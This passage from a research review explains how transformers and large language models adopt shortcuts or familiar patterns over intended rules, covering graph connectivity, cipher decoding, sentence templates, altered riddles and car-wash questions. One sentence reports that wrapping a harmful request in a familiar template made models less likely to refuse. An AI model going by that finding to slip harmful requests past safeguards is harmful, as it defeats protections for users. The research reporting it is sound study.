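In the cases so far, the network could represent the rule for every training example. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, examined what happens when the network can't represent it for all of them.

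A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined in pairs by edges. The task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of edges connects them. The transformer receives one token per node, which lists that node and its neighbours. Together these lists form a matrix M, with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours or the same node.

The intended algorithm multiplies M by itself. An entry of M² is above zero if the two nodes are at most two edges apart, an entry of M³ if they are at most three apart, and so on. A high enough power of M therefore shows, for every pair, whether the two nodes are connected. The shortcut is to count neighbours and call two nodes connected if both have many. In random graphs this is often right, because nodes with many neighbours tend to belong to the same large group.

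Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8 per cent chance of being present. On new graphs of this kind, it got every pair right almost every time. They then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, with each node joined to all the others in its group. In both tests, it got every pair right on almost none of the graphs.

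This measure is strict, since one mistake among 190 pairs makes the whole graph count as wrong. But the network's failure on the two groups can't be explained by an inability to connect distant nodes, because connected nodes there are only one edge apart.

### Two chains of ten nodes

The ten-node chains are also just within the limit of what a two-layer network can solve. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified design called a Disentangled Transformer, which has only attention and keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a running total. They proved that, with L layers, it can solve every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than 3^L edges apart. For two layers the limit is 9 edges, which is exactly the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

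The reach triples because each attention step joins three stretches, each as long as the previous reach. At the start, node 1's list contains nodes 1 and 2. In the first layer, node 1 can attend to any node whose list overlaps with its own. The farthest is node 3, whose list includes node 4, and node 1 copies that list. After this layer, every node's list covers the nodes up to three edges away. In the second layer, node 1's list overlaps with node 7's, so node 1 can copy that list and reach node 10.

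Ye and colleagues also proved that the limit can't be higher. If graphs have enough nodes, an L-layer network with any non-negative weights fails on some graph with a path of 3^L + 1 edges. In experiments, two-layer networks were reliable only for pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks only up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

### Splitting the weights into a rule and a shortcut

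The name a node happens to have shouldn't affect the answer. If swapping the names of nodes changes nothing else at any layer, and the weights are never negative, then the attention weights W of each layer must have the form

W = A ⊗ I + B ⊗ J

Here I is a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and J is a matrix of all 1s. A and B are small matrices whose entries are adjusted in training. The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the small matrix multiplies a full copy of I or J.

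When attention compares two nodes, the I part matches each entry in one node's list only with the entry for the same node in the other list, so it counts the nodes that appear in both. The J part matches every entry in one list with every entry in the other, which gives the product of the two lengths. The table shows both quantities in the first layer for the two chains. All the nodes shown have two neighbours, so each has a list of three entries.

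| Pair of nodes | Connected? | I part: nodes in both lists | J part: product of list lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 in one chain | Yes | 2 | 9 |
| 3 and 5 in one chain | Yes | 1 | 9 |
| 3 and 9 in one chain | Yes | 0 | 9 |
| 3 in one chain and 3 in the other | No | 0 | 9 |

The J part gives the same value for all four pairs, so it can't separate connected nodes from unconnected ones. The I part starts at zero for nodes 3 and 9, but becomes positive in the second layer, when the information held at the two nodes overlaps. For nodes in different chains, it stays at zero in every layer. Ye and colleagues call A ⊗ I the algorithmic channel and B ⊗ J the heuristic channel.

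A network can contain both the rule and the regularity. Ye and colleagues trained Disentangled Transformers without requiring the weights to be a mixture of the two channels, but the weights approached that form anyway.

### Which examples strengthen the shortcut

Training strengthens the shortcut when a small increase in B lowers the loss. For a given increase, let D be the amount by which the score of a pair rises, and let φ be the probability the network currently gives to "connected". The change in the loss is proportional to

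(sum of D over unconnected pairs) − (sum of D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs)

averaged over the training graphs. The first sum is a penalty for false connections. The second is a reward for raising the probability of true ones, and it depends heavily on φ. A connected pair with φ = 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, a pair with φ = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and a pair with φ = 0.01 has a weight of 99.

Pairs beyond the network's reach keep a low φ because the algorithmic channel alone scores them zero, and only the heuristic channel can raise that score. If D is equal for all pairs, one connected pair with φ = 0.01 offsets the penalty from 99 false connections.

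The theory gives the following effects for different training graphs, starting from a network without the shortcut.

| Training graph | Effect on the algorithm | Effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected, all paths within reach | Strengthens it | Weakens it, if the penalty exceeds the reward |
| Connected, all paths within reach | Strengthens it | Strengthens it until the network is confident about every pair |
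| Connected, some paths beyond reach | Strengthens it for near pairs only | Strengthens it |

Early in training, φ is low for nearly all connected pairs, so both channels grow. In a one-layer network, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, there was little left to improve on the near pairs, and the balance between false connections and unreachable pairs determined whether the shortcut shrank.

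### Removing the examples that are out of reach

The theory suggests fixing this by training only on graphs whose paths the network can follow. When Ye and colleagues trained the same two-layer standard transformer on random graphs with no path longer than 9, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two fully joined groups. In a one-layer Disentangled Transformer, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights rose to nearly 100 per cent by their measure.

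The restriction removed the graphs with the longest paths, which are the most chain-like in the training data, yet the network improved on chains. Greater similarity between training and test graphs therefore can't explain the improvement.

The remedy doesn't require perfect filtering. Networks still solved the chain graphs when a few out-of-reach graphs remained in the training data, as long as the algorithmic channel held more than about 90 per cent of the weights. But filtering too strictly also hurt performance. A one-layer network, which has a reach of 3, handled only the smaller of two chain tests when its training graphs had no path longer than 2. It handled both with a limit of 3 and struggled on both with a limit of 4.

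This second condition may explain why Ye and colleagues couldn't fix the original failure by adding layers. A three-layer network has a reach of 27, but no path in a 20-node graph can be longer than 19, so pairs beyond the network's reach can't have caused that failure. The results suggest the deeper network failed because the training data contained no examples at the limit of its reach. Ye and colleagues' proofs cover the effect of examples beyond the limit, but the need for examples at the limit is so far only an experimental finding.

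The proofs also rest on simplifications. They concern the Disentangled Transformer, with weights that are never negative and already have the two-channel form. The training graphs are random, the loss is a convenient substitute for the usual one, and the gradients are averages over all possible graphs. Most importantly, the theorem that the shortcut disappears assumes that the penalty for false connections exceeds the reward, but doesn't show that training on reachable graphs always makes this true. Ye and colleagues did not divide the weights of standard transformers into two channels, so the evidence for those networks is that the same limit appears and the same remedy works.

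Even so, the explanation may apply to other shortcuts in sequence models. Zhang and Li's transformers, which resorted to parity, and the 2024 reversing networks may both have had too few layers to follow the rule. The copying networks are harder to explain this way, because they could easily copy a string of 40 letters.

### Tasks that a counting program can solve

For some tasks, no selection of training examples may be enough for the rule to prevail. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP-L program that works at every length. RASP-L is a programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer.

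Later work made this more precise with C-RASP, a programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and compare the counts. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) works out which regular languages these programs can recognise. Regular languages are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check.

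Two of their examples look almost the same. One consists of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and the other uses ab and aabb. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on strings of up to 150. The transformers generalised much better on one task than on the other.

A running total of a's minus b's shows why they might. In the language with bbaa, the total goes above zero in an ab block and below zero in a bbaa block, so a program can count the steps of each kind of block separately and check that they stay in order. In the language with aabb, both blocks take the total above zero, so the program's counts for the two blocks get mixed together. For instance, the legal string aabbaabb and the illegal string abaababb reach each value of the total equally often and with the same letters.

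The tasks that are simple for a transformer can be surprising. A C-RASP program can check whether a string of any length has more a's than b's, which no machine with a fixed number of states can do. But no C-RASP program can determine which of two signals came last if other symbols may follow, even though this needs only one bit of memory. In earlier experiments, transformers also failed to generalise on that task. Across a broad set of regular languages, Yang, Veseli and colleagues found that C-RASP predicted transformers' success on longer strings better than earlier classifications did.

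The position signal has to suit the program. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), if a program never refers to relative places such as "the position just before this one", length generalisation is guaranteed for transformers without any position signal. If it does, the guarantee requires absolute positions.

The guarantee concerns an idealised learner, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as a series of transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that settle on the same algorithm. It doesn't ensure that one network trained on 40 letters will copy 41. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Gatmiry and colleagues' view that absolute positions prevent generalisation to longer sequences, though it seems to. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning* reports that the classification also predicts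 experimental results well, and that transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks outside it.

### How many sources the training data has

A network may rely on peculiarities of its training set even when a suitable program exists for the task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied how much there was to memorise. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them.

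A network can predict the next state by counting what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. It can also store the training chains' transition probabilities, work out which chain produced the sequence, and look up the answer. The stored probabilities give better predictions on training chains, because identifying a known chain takes fewer observations than estimating all its probabilities, but they are wrong for a new chain.

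The result depended on the number of chains in the training data.

| Training chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To use stored tables |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | To count, then later to use stored tables |
| More than about 7,000 | To count, with no later change expected |

The lower threshold results from competition between counting and memorising. The counting circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer as that number grows. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the later training. With 94 chains, the random seed alone determined whether a network ever learned to count.

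Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing the speed of each process. When they made the network learn the counting circuit more slowly, without changing what it could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. The threshold rose about tenfold when they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of the current chain.

The upper threshold probably reflects how many tables the network can store and retrieve. Gibson and colleagues couldn't observe the threshold directly, because a network might still change with more training, so they estimated it from how the delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks had memorised, was about 5,000 chains. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing a layer from the part that retrieves the tables reduced the limit by a factor of ten.

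In the middle range, further training replaces the general method with one that works only on the training chains. The stored tables are an informative regularity, like the minimum length of the bracket strings, and using them lowers the loss as long as the network can hold them. Murty and colleagues found the opposite order in question formation, where models learned the intended rule late. In that task, the intended rule and the competing rule both gave the right answer to every training question.

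### Errors that follow a rule

In all these cases the training answers were correct, but real text also contains wrong ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied when a model prefers the correct answers. He trained transformers on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in the other.

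Comparing the correct answer with a single error can overstate a model's preference for the correct answer. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten possible errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer ten times the probability of any one error. Krestnikov therefore divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and every possible error. On this measure, the model scores 50 per cent.

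When the errors in its training data were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. Comparing the correct answer only with the error that appeared in training would have given 77.6 per cent. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the model scored 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when all the answers compared had equal length, so it did not favour the truth over an equally regular false system.

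The effect with random errors is small and depends on the setup. Smaller models showed no preference on this data, but on a second set of problems the preference appeared in models starting at 12 million parameters.

Krestnikov first proposed that models reject errors more strongly when the false rule takes longer to describe, but he withdrew this after a direct test. He used false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. If description length mattered, the score should have risen with the amount stored, but it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent, respectively. The simplest rule scored above 50, so models sometimes somewhat reject even a consistent error, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

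Models did score lower when they could predict the error. Another experiment scored models against the same set of possible errors but changed how the training data picked one. When the choice was random, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored 54.5 to 56.8 per cent. When one digit of the problem determined the choice, they scored 43.1 to 44.7 per cent.

A model can score below 50 without preferring the false answer. When the correct answer was compared only with the error that the digit selected, it still scored 65 per cent in the one model size for which Krestnikov highlights this figure. The lower score could also come from weaker arithmetic, because the two groups of models didn't train on the same problems.

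### Where the accounts disagree

In most of these accounts, a regularity gains strength from training examples that the network's current version of the rule predicts poorly. These examples are the early stopping decisions in copying, the distant nodes in a graph, the short sequences from a known Markov chain, and the wrong answers that follow a false rule. The C-RASP results instead concern whether a transformer can apply the rule to longer inputs at all.

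Ye and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues disagree about what a larger network would do. Ye and colleagues' account implies that a larger network would extend the algorithm's reach, so that it solves more of the training data and leaves less for the shortcut. Gibson and colleagues' account implies that a larger network could memorise more chains, so it would need more varied data to retain the general method. Extra capacity helps whichever method was limited by a lack of it, which may partly explain why depth had no uniform effect on the bracket networks.

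More varied training data does not always have the same effect either. Adding new Markov chains favours counting, but adding graphs with longer paths favours the shortcut if those paths are too long for the network to handle by the rule. To make a copying network ignore length, one might widen the range of training lengths, which is consistent with both accounts, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest stopping at the longest strings the network can copy by the rule.

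The accounts also differ on whether the order of learning matters. Description length depends only on the final network and the data, so on that account an ideal learner would drop a redundant length pattern regardless of what it learned first. On the account in which circuits race, the order is decisive, which fits the finding that an earlier training task can determine how a model tracks permutations. One could test this on copying by slowing the part of the network that detects the end of the source, as Gibson and colleagues slowed the counting circuit. The data and the best possible network would stay the same, so if the network still learned to copy every training string perfectly but stopped early on long strings more often, the cause would be the order of learning.

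## Do large language models let familiar patterns override the task?

In most experiments on small networks, researchers built the training data themselves, so they knew which regularities it contained and which test inputs were unfamiliar. A large language model trains on trillions of tokens of text, which developers often don't publish, and nobody has a list of the regularities in that text. Researchers also can't easily establish that an input is out-of-distribution, because a problem that looks new may have appeared many times in slightly different words. They therefore have to guess which pattern a model may have learned, estimate how common that pattern is, and construct problems where following it gives a wrong answer.

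### Decoding a cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took this approach in *Embers of Autoregression*, testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that mostly have one right answer. They expected the models to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, because the models had learned mainly by predicting the next word.

One task was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". One test sentence was a question that ended with "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 decoded the last word, "bjy", as "own" instead of "owl".

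McCoy and colleagues made conflict inputs like this by taking ordinary sentences and changing one word in each to a similar but implausible one. Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. In a separate test, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of ordinary news sentences, but only 13 per cent of sentences with scrambled word order.

GPT-4's accuracy also varied with the size of the shift, in a way that difficulty can't explain. It decoded 82 per cent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. In a public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on each of the other 22, although the prompt named the shift and gave an example.

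GPT-4 put 80 per cent of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which appears about 150 times less often in the web text. With numbers, where both orders are common, it scored 82 per cent for ascending order and 80 per cent for descending, so reversing an order is not especially hard in itself.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of a likely answer with Bayes' rule:

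P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher, and the second measures how likely it is as text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's imperfect decoding makes "owl" fit "bjy" nine times as well as "own" does, but that "own" is 1,000 times as likely after "a bridge of their". The odds are then about 111 to 1 in favour of "own". If more precise decoding made "owl" fit 100,000 times as well, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl". A perfect decoder would give "own" zero probability, however common the word is.

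This multiplication resembles the log-linear blend that Bau and Andreas found in smaller models. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's errors look like those of a system that computes the two factors separately, not that GPT-4 actually does so.

### Three explanations for the same error

A model may give the familiar answer because it hasn't learned the rule, because it has learned the rule but follows the familiar pattern instead, or because it misreads the input, for example by treating a deliberate oddity as a typo.

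GPT-4's mistakes on different shift ciphers suggest different explanations. With a shift of 13, its answers were on average only 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct text, so it must have learned most of the rule. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4 changes, and some answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy. GPT-4 apparently had no working rule for that shift and produced familiar text instead. With a shift of 2, it once wrote "decryption" instead of "decision". "Decryption" is related to the instructions, which suggests that the model confused them with the text it was supposed to decode.

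Two tests can separate the explanations. The first is an unfamiliar problem that needs the same rule. A model that hasn't learned the rule will fail this problem too. The second is a direct question about the odd detail, such as which letter comes last in the coded text. A model that has misread the input will get this wrong. If a model passes both tests but still gives the familiar answer to the original problem, the pattern has probably overridden the rule.

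Asking the model to repeat the input is a less reliable check, because familiar wording may affect the repetition even if the model has read the input correctly. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had to repeat a sentence containing a typo often corrected it.

The line between lacking a rule and having one that a pattern overrides isn't always sharp. In the "owl" example, the model's rule favours the right letter by nine to one. This is enough when both words are equally plausible, but far too weak when the wrong one is 1,000 times as likely.

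### Reasoning models do better, but probability still matters

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It was much more accurate than GPT-4 on both, but like GPT-4 it still did better when the answer was more likely.

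The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, because o1 did well on both. It came back on harder versions of the tasks. When every word in a list began with the letter I, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the answers were less likely, it also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12.

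When o1 formed acronyms, it scored 100 per cent using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent using the second, but it wrote far more tokens of reasoning for the second task, which is much rarer. A familiar pattern can therefore make one task easier than another even when the model gets both right. Similarly, Models P and Q made the same decisions on training strings but with different confidence.

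Two later cipher studies separate the influences further. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) varies the likelihood of the answer, the popularity of the shift and the number of steps it requires. It reports signs of genuine reasoning alongside the effects of probability and memorisation. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses random letters as the coded text. Nothing in this input favours one shift over another, so any preference for certain shifts must come from the model. The study measures this bias in isolation, in small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, so it doesn't show how often such a bias overrides a readable message in the strongest models.

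Reasoning models seem to have followed the rule in at least one test where they could have used string length as a shortcut. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used a bracket task in which correct and incorrect strings differed in length. The models' answers often mentioned a stack, a form of memory suited to nested brackets, especially the answers from models with at least 7 billion parameters. This is weak evidence, because a model can mention a stack without using one. The test would be stronger if correct and incorrect strings had the same length.

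### When the form of a question becomes linked to its subject

In the cipher tests, the familiar pattern was in the answer, but it can also be in the grammar of the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies sentence templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If nearly all questions with this template are about geography, a model could learn to give a geographical answer to any question that has it, whatever the words mean.

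To test this, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, a family of openly available models, on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. The pairs came from Wikipedia and covered 17 relations in four domains: places, people, organisations and creative works. Each relation had its own template. The researchers then varied the wording and tested every version twice, once with the relation's own template and once with one from another domain.

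The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the usual template and then with the template from another domain. The examples illustrate the types of change and aren't from the training set.

| Version | Example | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
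| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words, same template | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase, new template | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

With the usual template, replacing words with their opposites hardly affected accuracy. Changing the template reduced accuracy with the exact wording by 41 to 54 points, and the largest model was no more robust than the smallest. If the models had simply memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the template shouldn't have reduced accuracy so much.

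The result is less clear evidence that grammar overrides meaning than it first appears. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, such as saying that one thing has "a fundamental association" with another, which gives almost no information about which relation is meant. The template was therefore a useful clue in training, and a template from another domain makes the question ambiguous. The results with random words also fit the hypothesis poorly. These sentences have the right sequence of parts of speech, but accuracy was at most 24 per cent, so the template alone was rarely enough.

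Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models with templates from FlanV2, a public training set. One of the tasks was to judge whether a message is positive or negative. For each message, they sorted the templates by whether a model had answered correctly with them, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms.

| Model | Templates it got right | Templates it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 |
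| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 | 33 |

The figures are the percentages of correct answers when the synonyms were used. Three of the models did much worse on the second group. Some difference would be expected whatever the cause, though, because the researchers formed the groups based on the models' own successes and failures. The test shows that these models were sensitive to wording, but a learned link between template and subject is only one possible reason. OLMo-2-7B is also the only one of the four models that definitely trained on this data.

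Shaib and colleagues found that adding a familiar template to a harmful request could also make a model less likely to refuse it. They didn't test reasoning models, and developers have since released much stronger models than those in the table.

### Riddles without a trick

Well-known problems are convenient tests because researchers can be fairly sure that they were in a model's training data, and can then change a detail so that the usual answer is wrong. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calls these altered problems "unpuzzles". In one, a famous puzzle about 100 lockers becomes so simple that the answer is obvious, but a Gemini model still gave 10, the answer to the original. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) made 149 alterations to 25 logic puzzles. The eleven models it tested solved the originals almost perfectly, but did worse than people on the altered versions.

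Writers were told to keep revising each unpuzzle until large models got it wrong, so the collection can show that the error exists but not how common it is.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves on Friday after a three-day visit, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle no longer needs a trick answer.

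Nine models answered each version ten times, and 100 people answered a few riddles each. On average, the models got 84.9 per cent of the originals right and 50.7 per cent of the altered riddles. People got 50.5 per cent of the originals right and 80.5 per cent of the altered riddles. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8 per cent involved looking for a trick.

To measure memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of riddles they completed almost exactly, followed by their accuracy on both versions.

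| Model | Completed from memory | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in the similarity score raised the odds of success on the original by 43 per cent and lowered them on the altered version by 24 per cent. This would be expected if a model that remembers a riddle tends to give the original answer even when it no longer fits.

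But memorisation doesn't make the error inevitable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles from memory, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 39 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had memorised more riddles.

The models must have learned the rule needed for most of these questions, which require little more than counting three days from Friday. They may have misread the questions, or read them correctly and let the familiar pattern override the rule, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Fascendini and colleagues could have done so by asking which day the cowboy left before asking how this was possible. A model that answers "Monday" and then explains that the horse is called Friday has read the question correctly and still followed the familiar pattern.

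All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the scores don't show how well they do when they can work through a question first. The comparison with people is also uneven, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded participants' answers to riddles they already knew, while the models had evidently memorised many of the riddles. People who know the original riddle might make the same mistake as the models.

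### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking. That is usually the better choice for a short distance, but here the car has to be at the car wash, a requirement the question doesn't mention. On a set of such questions about physical requirements, the models tested in *BrainBench* (2026) averaged 40 per cent. The paper attributes their errors to a failure to apply knowledge they have.

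Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, investigated this explanation with 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Each request contains numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to give a plan in 54.8 per cent of cases, compared with 44.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 41.2 per cent. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, so these results don't show how often models make such errors in everyday use. The newest models in the test date from April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

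Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the problem but gave a plan anyway in 13.5 per cent of cases, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0 per cent. Wu and colleagues re-tested answers of this kind from four models. When they pointed out the problem, or asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, more than 90 per cent of each model's answers became correct.

In these cases, the models had the knowledge and didn't act on it. The question without the task is better evidence of this than the first prompt, which reveals the problem. However, the re-test covered only answers that had already mentioned the problem, so it doesn't show whether the models had the relevant knowledge in other cases. It therefore can't support the paper's broader conclusion that the failure is generally one of suppressed knowledge.

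### The right answer for the wrong reason

Every request in Wu and colleagues' collection has a hidden problem, so a model that always looks for a reason to object would do well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *The Model Says Walk* by testing each question with and without the hidden requirement. For example, someone going to a car wash needs to bring the car if they want it washed, but not if they are only buying a gift card. A model that recommends driving in both cases gets the washing question right without taking the requirement into account.

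They first varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven openly available models. For each distance d they computed a score

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

which is above zero when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible over short distances. If the need for the car settled the matter, the score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance and wouldn't depend on it. Instead, it followed nearly the same curve as the score for the coffee shop, but lower by a roughly constant amount:

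s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) − c

The models therefore behaved as if they were adding two terms, like Models P and Q. In an invented example, a short distance contributes +6 and the need for the car −4, so the total is +2 and the model recommends walking with a probability of 88 per cent. The need for the car lowers the total, but the familiar pattern of walking short distances outweighs it. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

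The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving. Its score for the coffee shop was only +0.9 even at 10 metres, so lowering it by about 2.5 was enough to change the answer. It did better than the other models mainly because its preference for walking was weaker. Its score still depended on distance.

For models whose probabilities aren't available, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp light enough to carry. Human raters checked every pair. The table shows how often some of the ten models chose the option the requirement calls for, first when the requirement applied and then when it didn't. The last column is the difference, which would be 100 for a perfect model and zero for one that ignores the requirement.

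| | Requirement applies (%) | Doesn't apply (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 |

The best models are therefore good at this. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the human raters, whose score is probably too high because their judgements also decided which questions to keep. Most of the strong models' remaining errors came from applying requirements that weren't there, the opposite of the error in the viral question. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement but applied one unnecessarily in 18 per cent of cases.

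Questions like the one about the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. The models answered 73 per cent of these correctly when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92 per cent for other kinds. When the task was to have new tyres fitted across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Pairs also show whether a remedy works. Wu and colleagues found that instructing a model to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved its score, but they had no feasible tasks for comparison. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the difference between the two columns, by 4 points. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place was unavailable left its accuracy almost unchanged when the requirement applied,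 but raised the rate at which it applied the requirement unnecessarily by 31 points.

In another version of the questions, Li and colleagues stated the requirement outright, for example by adding that the couch is too heavy to carry, and compared this with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length about its fabric. The useful clause improved accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one in Llama 4 Scout, but by at most 7 points more in the strongest models, which rarely missed the requirement anyway. Where the useful clause helped, the model could follow the rule once the requirement was stated, so it probably didn't lack the rule entirely. But the improvement doesn't show whether the model had failed to infer the requirement or had given it too little weight.

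### Looking for the overruled answer inside the model

The best evidence that a pattern has overruled a rule would be finding the rule's answer inside the model while its output is wrong. *Reason to Rote* (2025) comes close to this with addition problems for which a model may give either a memorised answer or the true sum. The model added correctly when it was given the correct first token of the answer, so it still had the ability, like the SCAN transformers that could continue once researchers blocked the EOS token. Activation patching also showed that the last position in the prompt, where the model chooses that first token, mattered most.

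*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) looked for separate model components for recall and reasoning, using 30 factual questions and 30 puzzles, many from linguistics competitions. Disabling the components most involved in recall sharply reduced accuracy on the factual questions but not on the puzzles. Disabling those most involved in reasoning had the reverse pattern of effects. But the experiment tested recall and reasoning on different questions, so it doesn't show what happens when they produce competing answers to the same question.

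Similar conflicts can occur when a model acts as an agent, carrying out a task in steps, such as on a web page. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces the task and leaves everything else unchanged. If the old task was to choose the blue item and the new one is to choose the red, an agent that still chooses blue is responding to the context instead of the task. Because only the instructions differ, activation patching could be used to find where in the network the new task stops having an effect.

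The same kind of experiment could be run on both the altered riddles and the paired questions, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a next step for theirs. A researcher could give the model the altered cowboy riddle and check whether the hidden states just before the answer still contain "Monday". If they contain "Friday" instead, the model has misread the question. If they contain "Monday" and the model still names the horse, the researcher could remove the components that recall the original riddle. If the model then gave the literal answer and remained as accurate on unfamiliar questions, that would be good evidence that the remembered answer had overridden one the model could already work out.

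## What if the unwanted pattern lies in the preference data or the reward?

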